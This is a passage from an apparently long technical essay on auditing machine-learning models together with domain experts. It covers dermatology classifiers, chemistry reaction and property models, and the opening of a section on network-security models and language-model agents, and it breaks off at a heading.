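| What changed in the picture | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Valid |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Valid |
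| Atypical pigment network | More malignant in three classifiers | Valid |
| Blue-white veil | More malignant, most clearly in SIIM-ISIC | Valid |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Debatable, may reflect age or sun exposure |
| More texture in the surrounding skin | More benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Debatable, may reflect age, sun exposure or part of the body |
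| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs | Debatable, may reflect part of the body |
| Pinker image | Differs between classifiers | Almost certainly undesirable |

Darker pigment was the most frequent change for every classifier and both kinds of image. This is reassuring, since dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But an auditor also needs to know whether a cue pushes the classifier towards malignant or benign. ModelDerm missed one melanoma partly because it counted the lesion's darkness as evidence against melanoma.

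The pink tint is easier to reject as a valid sign of disease because it often covers the whole image, as a change in lighting or camera settings would. The auditors also tested it without the generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and recording the classifiers' outputs. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. A change in a clinic's lighting might therefore change the diagnoses.

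Darker skin around a lesion was harder to interpret. In ordinary photographs it shifted the classifiers' predictions towards "malignant", but it could reflect a shadow, a camera setting or a patient with darker skin. DeGrave tried to separate these explanations by changing the brightness of images in three ways, but the conclusions depended on the method. A classifier may be treating a patient's darker skin as a sign of cancer, but the audit did not establish this.

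Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the results for ordinary photographs, but not those for dermoscopic images, where hair usually made the output more benign.

### What each group contributed

DeGrave's thesis lists what each author contributed. DeGrave prepared the data, rebuilt the classifiers and wrote the software for the counterfactuals and the follow-up experiments. Joseph Janizek worked with DeGrave on the software for the heat maps. The dermatologists, Zhuo Ran Cai and Daneshjou, examined the picture pairs and heat maps and supplied the clinical context. Su-In Lee, a computer scientist, obtained the funding and supervised the study with Daneshjou. All five analysed data, designed further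 experiments and wrote the paper.

The interpretability specialists and the dermatologists depended on each other in this audit. Without the generators, the dermatologists would have had no pictures to compare. The pictures came with no explanation of what had changed or whether the change was a good reason for a diagnosis, so the specialists needed the dermatologists to work that out. The specialists also needed the classifiers' parameters, because training a generator requires tracing how each change to a picture affects the classifier's output.

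The groups' expertise overlapped. Lee's *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine* lists DeGrave and Janizek as students in a programme that combines medical and research training, and Daneshjou is a professor of both dermatology and biomedical data science. The audit is therefore better evidence that both kinds of knowledge are useful than that different people must supply them.

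It also had no comparison group. People without medical training can see that one picture is pinker, so they might have recorded some of the same differences. They would probably not have recognized an atypical pigment network, and they could not have said which cues dermatologists accept. Giving the same pairs to a few computer scientists would have shown how much the dermatologists added to describing the differences, as distinct from judging whether they were valid signs of disease.

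### Explaining one black box with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generative models for this purpose because a generator is itself a black box. A change in the picture may therefore reflect the generator's behaviour instead of the classifier's.

DeGrave and colleagues have a partial answer. The colour experiment gave the same result without a generator, and when they retrained generators from scratch, the same attributes changed. But retraining can't reveal a weakness that every generator of this design shares. For example, DeGrave suspects that these generators rarely change the size of a lesion. If so, size could affect a classifier's output but hardly appear in the dermatologists' notes.

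Kelly and colleagues alter images without a generator, so the changes don't depend on a second network. Their method takes an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds a similar one that it labels diseased. It identifies the pixels that are enough to produce the "diseased" label, then gradually moves a patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the label changes. The result stays closer to the original photograph than a generated image would. However, the altered patch doesn't have to look like anything medical, and Kelly and colleagues say that an audit doesn't require it to. Such a patch may be enough to show that a classifier is fragile, but a dermatologist can't easily judge whether a cue is valid if it doesn't look like anything found on skin.

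### Testing the audit on classifiers with known targets

None of this shows how often such an audit is right, because nobody knows what the five classifiers use. Rahman and colleagues addressed this problem with control models. They also worked in the opposite direction from DeGrave and colleagues, changing a named concept and measuring the classifier's answer. DeGrave and colleagues had fixed the classifier's answer and asked what had changed in the picture.

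Their generator has seven settings, one for each structure on the 7-point checklist: pigment network, blue-white veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression, where part of the lesion has faded. The auditor moves one setting from 0 to 1, keeps the other six fixed, and records the change in the classifier's logit,

logit = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the predicted probability of melanoma.

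The settings don't reliably change only the intended structure. Rahman and colleagues checked the generated images with a separate concept model, which estimates how strongly each structure is present. Only the settings for pigment network, vessels, pigmentation and regression raised the estimate for their own structure more than any other setting did. On realistic starting images, even the pigmentation setting raised the estimate for veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the estimate for pigmentation by only 3.2.

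Rahman and colleagues decided in advance how their audit had to perform on two control classifiers, one trained to detect pigmentation and the other to detect veil. For each classifier, the matching setting had to have the largest positive and statistically significant effect with at least three of four sets of starting values. This happened with all four sets for the pigmentation classifier but with none for the veil classifier, so the audit did not meet the rule.

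The fault was mainly in the veil control. Its "high" and "low" training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in their veil labels, but by 1.22 in vessels and 1.12 in pigment network. The control had evidently learned some of these other differences, since the vessel and pigmentation settings each moved its logit by 4.9, while the veil setting moved it by 1.2. The audit may have described the control fairly well, even though the control did not detect veils as intended.

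The 16 paired controls that later passed covered the four concepts with working settings, four for each. Rahman and colleagues matched the images in every pair on the other six concepts. They designed this test after seeing the first one fail, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing at the first attempt, though they fixed the pass mark before running it.

Another problem was that the same concept model had labelled the images for both the generator and the controls. If it had mistaken hairs for pigment network, the setting and the control would both have responded to hair, and the audit would still have passed. Rahman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with labels from their separate concept model. All 12 controls for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation passed. They could not test regression because it had only 37 usable pairs of training images, fewer than the required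 50.

The 12 passes represent fewer than 12 independent successes because the four controls for each concept were trained on the same pairs and differed only in random seed or network type. Rahman and colleagues therefore count the passes as support for three concepts.

### How concept activation vectors compared

A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that represents a concept. An auditor finds it the same way as the ink probe's direction, by fitting a linear classifier to separate the activations for images that show the concept from those for a random set of other images. The vector *v* is the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1. The auditor uses it to test how the network's output changes as the activations move in that direction.

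For each image, the auditor calculates the slope of the logit in the direction *v*. The score is the share of images with a positive slope:

score = (number of images where slope along *v* > 0) / (number of images).

If moving the activations slightly towards "pigment network" would raise the melanoma logit in 120 of 160 images, the score is 0.75. The auditor then compares this score with scores for vectors built from random sets of images. The score depends only on whether the logit would rise in each image, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

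This method recovered the target in 11 of the 16 controls that the other audit had identified correctly. It failed on all four controls built on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches, and on one of the other pigmentation controls. It also passed the faulty veil control, but that result was circular because the control's training images and the images that defined the veil vector were selected using the same labels.

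Part of the weakness came from applying the method in the last layers of two types of network. In those layers, the slope along a given vector is the same for every image, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layers and software they tested. They did not run the method on the 12 controls with the second set of labels.

Passing the controls doesn't guarantee a correct account of a real classifier. A simple regression of the classifier's output on the estimated concepts also identified all 16 targets, but it disagreed with the audit about the melanoma classifiers. It ranked vessels first, while the audit found large effects for pigmentation and regression structures and almost none for vessels. The image pairing had made the controls easy for the statistical regression by removing most of the correlation between concepts. Real melanomas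 often show several of these structures together, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to any one of them.

### Classifiers that had learned nothing about melanoma

Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels. Their responses were significantly positive in 13% of tests, and 11 of the 18 responded more to pigmentation than to the other three working settings, although an auditor might expect such classifiers not to respond to any concept in particular.

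Darkening a lesion will usually change a network's output even if the network has learned nothing about melanoma. The significance test compared many images from one network. If a setting raises the logit by 0.01 in almost every image, the effect will be statistically significant although it is far too small to matter. The test also doesn't show whether another network with the same training would respond in the same way.

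A more useful measure is the standardized margin,

margin = (effect of the target setting − largest effect of any other setting) / *SD*,

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images. All eight controls for pigment network, all eight for vessels and seven of the eight for pigmentation had larger margins than any shuffled classifier. The regression controls had margins close to zero, so their earlier passes mean little. Rahman and colleagues devised this measure after seeing the results, and it needs a test on new controls.

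The pigmentation setting raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main image collection and in all six trained on a second collection. The average increase in the first group was 3.12, enough to raise a predicted probability of 10% to about 72%. Measured in standard deviations, the average effect was 1.01 for the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for the shuffled classifiers, which serve as a baseline. However, the 95th percentile for the shuffled classifiers was 0.88, close to the average for the main ones.

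This agrees with DeGrave and colleagues' finding that classifiers use the lesion's pigmentation, but it doesn't isolate pigment as the cause. In a later analysis, Rahman and colleagues attributed part of the effect to the change in estimated pigmentation (0.38 to 1.38 logits, depending on the classifier) and part to the change in the image's average colour (0.38 to 1.40 logits). A darker lesion also darkens the image's average colour, so it is difficult to separate pigmentation, the medically valid cue, from average colour, the doubtful one. Most of the variation in the classifiers' responses remained unexplained.

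### What only a dermatologist could have tested

No dermatologist examined the generated images in this study. The labels for the controls were predictions by two concept models, both trained on the same collection of expert-labelled images. A mistake common to both models could therefore have gone undetected in the second round of tests.

Rahman and colleagues compared the second model with expert labels from another medical centre on 200 images. The model did well on streaks, regression and veil, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.92. It was not much better than guessing at telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one, with an AUC of 0.58. This distinction matters because the 7-point checklist counts only an atypical network as a major sign of melanoma. The other centre had not labelled vessels or pigmentation, so this check gives either weak support or none for the three concepts that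 passed both rounds.

The controls therefore show that the audit can recover what a concept model labels "pigment network", but not that a dermatologist would see an atypical pigment network in the pictures. They also don't test the step DeGrave and colleagues relied on most, in which dermatologists compare two pictures and describe the difference. All the control targets were structures inside the lesion, so the results provide little evidence about hair, lighting or the surrounding skin.

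One experiment could test both halves of the audit together. Interpretability specialists would train control classifiers on known cues, including a few in the background, and generate pairs of pictures as DeGrave and colleagues did. Dermatologists who didn't know the cues would then describe the pairs. The share of controls for which they named the right cue would directly measure how well this kind of joint audit works. Adding classifiers trained on shuffled labels would show how often dermatologists name a convincing cue when none exists.

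### Sun-damaged skin around a lesion

Even if we knew exactly which features a classifier uses, we would still have to judge whether they are valid signs of disease. That is difficult to judge for the skin around a lesion. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), studied a network that distinguishes seven kinds of skin lesion. Heat maps showed that areas outside the lesion mattered more when the network predicted actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch caused by sunlight, than when it predicted any other kind.

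This has a medical basis, even though it looks like a shortcut. Long-term sun damage causes actinic keratoses and is always present in the skin around them, but not necessarily around other lesions. Tschandl and colleagues taught medical students to look for it, and the students' rate of correct diagnoses for pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Weber, Sinz and colleagues then studied the sign itself in *Perilesional Sun Damage Is a Diagnostic Clue for Pigmented Actinic Keratosis* (2021).

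The same sign is less useful for telling a melanoma from a mole. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, and DeGrave cites evidence that the skin around melanomas is sun-damaged more often than the skin around benign moles. But no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes brown spots on the surrounding skin.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a sign is:

LR = P(sign | disease) / P(sign | no disease).

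Suppose sun damage surrounds 95% of actinic keratoses and 30% of other lesions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2. If a lesion has a 10% chance of being an actinic keratosis, finding sun damage around it raises that chance to 26%. If sun damage surrounds 45% of melanomas and 30% of moles, the ratio is 1.5, and finding sun damage raises a 10% chance of melanoma to only 14%.

Even a weak sign may be legitimate, depending on what the doctor already knows. Older people tend to have more sun damage, so a classifier that uses sun damage may partly be estimating the patient's age. That estimate could be useful in an app that receives only a photograph, but a dermatologist who has already considered the patient's age would be counting it twice. The classifier might also give a falsely reassuring score to a young patient with a melanoma on undamaged skin.

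The classifier may also have learned the sign because it helped with a different task. DeepDerm's developers trained it to separate malignant lesions from benign ones in general, and sun damage may well help with that. DeGrave and colleagues tested it only on melanomas and their look-alikes. A dermatologist judging the sign therefore needs to know which diagnoses the clinic will use the classifier to distinguish, since these may differ from the ones it was trained to distinguish.

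More textured skin shifted the outputs of Scanoma and ModelDerm toward benign. This is puzzling if the texture came from sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma and so should have the opposite effect. But prominent skin grooves can also indicate a part of the body, such as the palms or soles, where melanomas may be more or less common in the training images. A dermatologist can suggest both explanations, but choosing between them would require new photographs in which sun damage varies and the part of the body stays the same.

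## Chemistry: correct predictions made for chemically wrong reasons

Chemists have written down much of what they know as rules that software can apply, and laboratories can often test a doubtful rule by experiment. Auditors of skin classifiers have far fewer such rules and much less opportunity to run experiments. Published audits of models for reaction prediction and drug discovery therefore tend to compare a model's reasons with a computed rule, whereas DeGrave and colleagues, who audited skin classifiers, asked two dermatologists.

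An early example is *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021), which audited the Molecular Transformer, then the leading model for predicting the products of chemical reactions. The model reads the starting materials as SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and writes out the product in the same notation. On reactions taken from US patents, its first answer matched the recorded product about 90% of the time.

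### Tracing a prediction to atoms and to training reactions

To trace a prediction to parts of the starting materials, Kovács and colleagues used integrated gradients. This attribution method moves the input gradually from an uninformative baseline *x*′ to the real input *x*, and adds up how strongly the output *F* responds to each part *i* on the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

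The parts' scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). The baseline, *x*′, was a row of full stops, which only separate molecules in SMILES.

The researchers defined *F* as the probability of the correct product minus the probability of a plausible wrong one. Every atom matters to the probability of a single product, since leaving out any carbon would make the answer wrong, but the difference depends mainly on whatever favors one product over the other. They added up the scores within each ring, branch and reagent, and counted a group as important if its total was well above its share under an even split.

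To trace a prediction to the training data, they averaged the network's activations over the text of a reaction, which gave a list of 256 numbers, *u*. They compared it with the list *v* for each training reaction:

similarity = 1 / (1 + ‖*u* − *v*‖).

The training reactions with the highest similarity are the ones the network represents most like the new reaction. They may not have caused the prediction, and only retraining the network without them could show whether they did.

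### Three reactions

In an epoxidation, an oxygen atom adds across a double bond between two carbons. If a molecule has two such bonds, the oxygen tends to add to the one with more carbon groups attached, because these groups make the bond richer in electrons. The model picked the right bond, giving the correct product a probability of 0.43, only 0.025 more than the alternative. The attribution highlighted two methyl groups on that bond, which a chemist would also use to explain the result. The model also got two examples from the chemical literature right, one of them with a reagent that appears only 14 times in the training data. Kovács and colleagues conclude that the model was right for the right reason, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the margin was tiny and the scores on the rest of the molecule were hard to interpret.

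A Diels–Alder reaction joins two molecules by forming a ring of six atoms. The model got this reaction wrong and gave zero probability to the products that could actually form. Of the three most similar training reactions, one was recorded incorrectly and the other two joined carbon atoms by a different process. A search of the whole dataset of more than 470,000 reactions found only seven that fitted the Diels–Alder pattern.

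The model made a correct prediction for a wrong reason about a Friedel–Crafts acylation. The starting molecule was fluorobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a fluorine on one and a hydrogen on each of the others. The reaction replaces one hydrogen with an acyl group, which attaches through a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. The acyl group can go next to the fluorine, one place further round (the meta position) or directly opposite (the para position), depending largely on what is already on the ring. Fluorine directs the acyl group mainly to the para position, while groups that pull electrons out of the ring direct it to the meta position.

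The model correctly predicted the para product, which a patent reports at a yield of 90%. But the attribution score for the fluorine was close to zero, and the score for the reagent was much higher. If the fluorine had little effect on the prediction, replacing it should make no difference, so Kovács and colleagues swapped it for groups that direct to meta. The model still predicted para. In one case the score for the new group favoured meta, but too weakly to change the prediction.

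The training data may explain the error, because always answering "para" would be right for 98% of the reactions of this type. To test this, Kovács and colleagues trained new copies of the network on artificial reactions with different proportions of the two products, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The copy trained on equal numbers soon predicted each product half the time. The copy trained on nine para products for every meta one favoured para, though less so after longer training. The copy trained on a hundred to one never learned to predict meta. The imbalance is therefore enough to produce the error. It is less clear whether the balanced copy had learned the chemical rule, because a network that guessed would also predict each product half the time.

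Kovács and colleagues judged all this against textbook principles and published reactions, and they report no separate panel of chemists. A practising chemist might have objected to the altered molecules, because groups that direct to meta also make the ring less reactive, and strong ones usually stop a Friedel–Crafts acylation. The right answer for some of these molecules may be "no reaction". The model can't learn that answer from the patent data, which, as Kovács and colleagues point out, contains no failed reactions. This reaction also seldom makes meta products, which may partly explain why they are rare in the data. The model's para predictions were still wrong, but a rule that accepts only "meta" leaves out the possibility of no reaction.

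### Near-copies in the test set

Even if the model relied on habits like this, it could score 90% partly because many test reactions closely resembled training reactions. Medicinal chemists often make a series of molecules by varying the groups around one core, and a random split puts some of each series in the training set and some in the test set.

Kovács and colleagues compared reaction products using Tanimoto similarity, which divides the number of small structural patterns that two molecules share by the total number found in either. Two products with 40 patterns each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/50, or 0.6. After a random half-and-half split into training and test sets, 78% of test reactions had a product with a similarity above 0.5 to at least one training product.

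They then moved every test reaction whose product was too similar into the training set and retrained the Molecular Transformer, along with WLDN5, a model that treats molecules as graphs instead of text:

| Products allowed in the test set | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Similarity to training products below 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Similarity to training products below 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

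On the strictest test, the Molecular Transformer's error rate rose from 9.6% to 25.4%. The near-copies may not account for all of the increase, because the new test sets also covered more kinds of reaction (about 4,900, compared with 3,000) and so included more rare ones. Every kind still appeared in the training data.

### Networks that learned the wrong rule

Nobody knows exactly what the Molecular Transformer should have relied on in each reaction. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, had avoided this difficulty by inventing 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl". They used software to label real molecules from a public database according to these rules. In each dataset, every combination of present and absent groups was equally common.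 They then trained two types of network to predict the labels.

To score the explanations, they used an attribution AUC. For a group that the rule requires, this is the chance that an atom inside the group gets a higher score than an atom outside it. For a group that must be absent, the scores count in reverse. These are some of the results:

| Rule | Predictions: graph convolution | Predictions: message passing | Attributions: graph convolution | Attributions: message passing |
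|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Of the 32 networks, 31 had a prediction AUC of at least 0.98, and the other had 0.94. The attributions were good for single groups and mostly worse for combinations.

A low attribution score could also result from a flaw in the attribution method. Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, describe one such weakness in integrated gradients. If the output equals the smaller of two inputs, the method gives the smaller input all the credit. With inputs of 1 and 2 and a baseline of zero, the scores are 1 and 0, although the output depends on both. Similarly, if a network had correctly learned "fluoride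 and carbonyl", the method might give one of the two groups a low score even though the network uses both.

McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules to check whether the networks had learned the rules. One molecule had the three groups its rule required (a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring), and its predicted probability of binding was 0.97. The attribution had wrongly highlighted some ring atoms near the amine, so they added one more carbon between the ring and the amine. The molecule still had all three groups, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution score, which showed that the networks for those rules had learned something other than the rule.

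The computed rule determined which predictions were wrong, but a person had to design the edits. Deleting an atom can leave a molecule that violates valence rules, and the network may then be reacting to an impossible input. McCloskey and colleagues therefore call the human analyst's role key. They made the edits themselves and do not report involving outside chemists.

They also turned the method into a test for real datasets. A chemist proposes which parts of a molecule make it bind, software relabels the dataset by that rule, and the auditor checks whether a network trained on the new labels finds the right atoms. They tried this with molecules collected for ADRB2, a human receptor protein. The proposed rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen. The network predicted perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, and only the nitrogen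 stood out consistently. The rule covers nine atoms, so a network that ranked the nitrogen first and the other eight last would also score 1/9, or 0.11. An edited molecule that broke the rule still got a predicted probability of 0.995.

This result shows that a network can't learn from the dataset to distinguish the full rule from a simpler one. McCloskey and colleagues expect the same bias to affect networks trained on real binding measurements, but the result doesn't show what those networks would learn. The problem also occurs in other kinds of models. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) reports very high AUCs but poor attributions for logistic regression and random forests on artificial datasets.

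### What an untrained network already encodes

More recent audits use probes to examine the inside of the network. Probes for chemical properties take little work to build because software can apply chemical rules to calculate the size or polarity of any molecule, so an auditor can label tens of thousands of examples without asking a chemist.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed the activations of SynFlowNet, a model that designs molecules by combining purchasable starting materials through known reactions. The model had learned to maximize a computed score of drug-likeness. The probes predicted molecular size almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996) and detected halogen atoms with an AUC of 1.000, but they predicted drug-likeness much less accurately (*R*² = 0.59).

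They then repeated the test on the same network with random weights. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on all eleven properties. For drug-likeness, the two scored 0.581 and 0.586. The network's input already lists the atoms and bonds, and the probes can still read these properties from it after random processing. Training did change the network, since only the trained one can design good molecules, but the probes couldn't detect the change. In Wesp and colleagues' study of medical images, an untrained network did much worse than a trained one, presumably because pixels don't list organs the way a molecular graph lists atoms. A S and colleagues tested only one untrained network, but testing another is unlikely to make the 0.005 gap in drug-likeness important.

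They also trained sparse autoencoders on SynFlowNet's activations. One run produced separate features for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine, which a chemist would recognize at once. But features from different runs matched each other hardly better than random directions did, with average similarities of 0.237 and 0.214. Only 2.7% of features passed 0.5, a level that no random pair reached. It is also unknown whether an autoencoder trained on the untrained network would find the same halogen features. Software supplied all the labels, and the study reports no ratings by chemists. Some checks were impossible because only the trained network's recorded activations had survived, so anyone planning an audit should keep the model itself.

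Other evidence for learned chemistry needs similar caution. *ChemBART* (2026) infers from the distances between a reaction model's vectors for different elements that the model has captured concepts such as electronegativity. It also infers from a pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs parts of its input, that the model recognizes the attraction between charges. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) warns that attention maps are not necessarily faithful explanations. It lists three kinds of stronger evidence: agreement with experts, consistent behaviour under controlled changes to the input, and good performance on kinds of reaction withheld from training.

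### Changing the computation

Interventions can show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, studied a transformer that writes molecules as SMILES. To write a valid molecule, it has to keep track of how many more bonds each atom can form. A probe read this number from the activations with 99.08% accuracy. When they pushed the activations along the probe's direction, double and triple bonds became more likely and single bonds less likely, as expected chemically. But this seldom changed which bond the model wrote, so other parts of the network probably track the number too.

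They also removed attention heads, the units that carry out attention. SMILES marks the two ends of a ring with the same digit, as in C1CCCCC1 for cyclohexane. Removing one head involved in matching these digits cut the share of valid molecules from almost 100% to 25.4%, while removing random heads left it at 90.3% on average. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chemical Language Models* found that attention in two other models matched molecular geometry only weakly, but that intervening on directions found by probes did affect the computation in both.

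In Varadi and colleagues' experiments, a molecule is valid if its written form follows the notation's grammar and its atoms have allowable numbers of bonds. Software can check both completely, but a valid molecule may still be impossible to make or useless as a drug. The researchers used chemists' SMARTS search patterns to shortlist autoencoder features, because inspecting thousands by hand takes too much time and expertise. They don't report using a panel of chemists.

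Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Steering Beyond Endpoint Alignment in Chemical Reaction Models*, applied a related idea to reactions. Their model transforms its internal representation of the input molecule into a representation of the answer. They split this change into a part that points straight at the encoded correct answer and a part perpendicular to it. In retrosynthesis, working backwards from a product to its starting materials, the full change produced the correct answer 64.4% of the time. The part pointing at the correct answer produced it only 10% of the time by itself, while the perpendicular part did so 63.0% of the time. These results suggest that the model does not simply move towards the right answer, although its decoder decodes the encoded answer poorly, which accounts for some of the gap. The split also requires knowing the correct answer, so it can help explain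 past errors but can't flag new ones. Software scored the results by comparing bonds with the recorded reactions.

### Do heat maps of molecules match the chemistry?

Chemists are most likely to encounter these methods as heat maps that colour each atom by its effect on a prediction. *When machine learning models learn chemistry I* (Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes WISP, a way to test such maps. It uses matched molecular pairs, which are pairs of molecules that differ by one small change, such as a fluorine in place of an amino group. If a map is right, the difference between the two molecules' atom scores should match the difference in the property being predicted.

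To score an atom, WISP replaces it with up to 12 other elements, discards impossible molecules and averages the change in the prediction. It then calculates *r*², the squared correlation between differences in atom scores and differences in the property across many pairs. A value of 1 means a perfect linear match.

Janssen and colleagues began with log P, which measures how much a substance prefers an oily liquid to water. The Crippen method estimates log P by adding a fixed contribution for each type of atom, so the correct map is known exactly. They went on to measured properties, and in a second paper, *When machine learning models learn chemistry II* (2026), to drug binding and toxicity. The table shows how well the maps matched the actual property:

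| Property | Model's accuracy on new molecules | *r*², training pairs | *r*², new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crippen log P | *r*² = 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Solubility in water | *r*² = 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Measured log P | *r*² = 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Binding to Factor Xa, a clotting protein | *r*² = 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Mutagenicity in the Ames test | 80% correct | 0.86 | 0.09 |

For Factor Xa and mutagenicity, the heat maps look excellent on molecules the model was trained on and are almost useless on new ones. This matters when auditors choose examples to show a chemist. In one Factor Xa pair from the training set, a bromine compound binds about seven times as strongly as its iodine counterpart, and the heat map correctly favours the bromine.

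The type of model may be partly responsible. The last two rows come from random forests, and the others from graph networks. When Janssen and colleagues trained a simpler, less accurate model on measured log P, its maps' scores also fell sharply, from 0.87 on training pairs to 0.17 on new ones. They conclude that the mutagenicity model relied mainly on numerical correlations and failed to learn the chemistry. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the scores support. Two similar molecules usually differ only slightly, so a model can be useful overall and still get most of these differences wrong. In the Ames data, the actual difference between two molecules can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the correlation is a crude measure. But the example maps also did not consistently mark some groups that chemists have long linked to mutations.

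Khasanova and Tetko got a more favourable result on Ames data. Their network had an AUC of 0.85, and all five attribution methods picked out the known toxic group in three example molecules. They then gradually made the model worse by reversing some of the training labels. When its AUC fell to around 0.65, the methods began to disagree sharply and the highlighted atoms made less chemical sense. They therefore blame poor explanations more on poor models than on poor attribution methods.

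The two findings are compatible, since three examples can look right even when the average over many pairs is poor. Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five trace the output back through the network in closely related ways, so their nearly identical scores are unsurprising. Both studies used a computed score and published lists of toxic groups as the standard, and the researchers read the example maps themselves. Neither reports using an independent panel of chemists.

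### Where a rule can't replace a chemist

Computed rules are fast, consistent and open to inspection, while chemists often disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. There is little reason to ask a chemist, for example, whether a molecule contains a carbonyl group. Rules work less well when the effect of a group depends on its surroundings.

This happens even in Crippen log P, which is itself a rule. A carbonyl group contributes +0.11 next to an aromatic ring but −0.15 in an aliphatic setting. Janssen and colleagues used the exact contributions but scored only the part of each pair that had changed. The match with log P was 0.93 instead of 1.00, because the change had also altered the contributions of neighbouring atoms. A chemist would know to look at those atoms too. For reactions, a skilled chemist also considers details beyond the molecule, such as the reaction conditions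 and scale, which the Molecular Transformer never received.

Feasibility is harder to reduce to a rule. Several routes can lead to the same product, but Shen and colleagues note that datasets usually record only one. A model that proposes a different workable route is marked wrong, so the 64.4% probably understates how many of its proposals are usable. A chemist could recognize some of these alternatives.

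Software can do part of the job. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) checks the proposals of synthesis-planning programs by predicting how electrons would move at each step. Its model was right more than 96% of the time on the two largest datasets when it was also given the molecules that the step produces, but with that information the task is close to transcription. A plausible mechanism may also lose out to a faster side reaction in the flask. In *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025) look for a minimal set of atoms and bonds that is sufficient for a model's prediction of whether a reaction will work. Their explanations often include redundant atoms but consistently capture the essential ones. A chemist or an experiment still has to establish whether the prediction is right.

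The usual rules for toxicity are lists of structural alerts, which are chemical groups that often cause harm. A harmless molecule can contain an alert, for example because a neighbouring group blocks its effect. Scoring models against the list would penalise a model that correctly ignores the alert in that molecule, and would give a perfect score to one that only looks up alerts and so adds nothing to the list.

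Laboratory tests can settle some of these cases. The Ames test shows whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria, but one result doesn't show which atoms are responsible. To find out, chemists need to test a matched pair of compounds, one with the suspected group and one without it. Interpretability specialists could pick out the molecules on which the model's attributions and the alert list disagree most, and chemists could say which matched pairs are practical to make. The Ames result doesn't establish whether a compound is safe for patients at a given dose, which is a judgement for a toxicologist.

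## Cybersecurity: judging what an agent did and what it took to be real

Early security models were as narrow as the skin and chemistry models. They labelled each connection in a record of network traffic as harmless or hostile. In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues audited published models of this kind by training a small decision tree, made of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce a model's answers on many connections. Someone who knows network traffic can read such a tree, and the trees exposed shortcuts, spurious correlations and failures on unfamiliar traffic.

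Every packet of internet data carries a counter called "time to live", which each router lowers by one. Linux machines usually start it at 64 and Windows machines at 128. In a hypothetical training set where all the attackers used Linux and all the office computers used Windows, the extracted tree might test only whether the counter is above 64. It would classify the training data perfectly, but a network engineer would see that it detects operating systems rather than attacks.

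The auditor also has to check that the tree describes the model. Fidelity is the share of connections that the tree and the model classify the same way. If a model flags 10 of 1,000 connections, a tree that labels every connection harmless still has a fidelity of 99%. The auditor should therefore also calculate fidelity on the flagged connections alone, where this tree scores zero.

General language models now do security work as agents. They run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, sometimes for more than a day. A small decision tree can't summarize this behavior. The auditor has to work out what the agent took its situation to be, and then judge whether its actions were acceptable.

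### The July diagnosis

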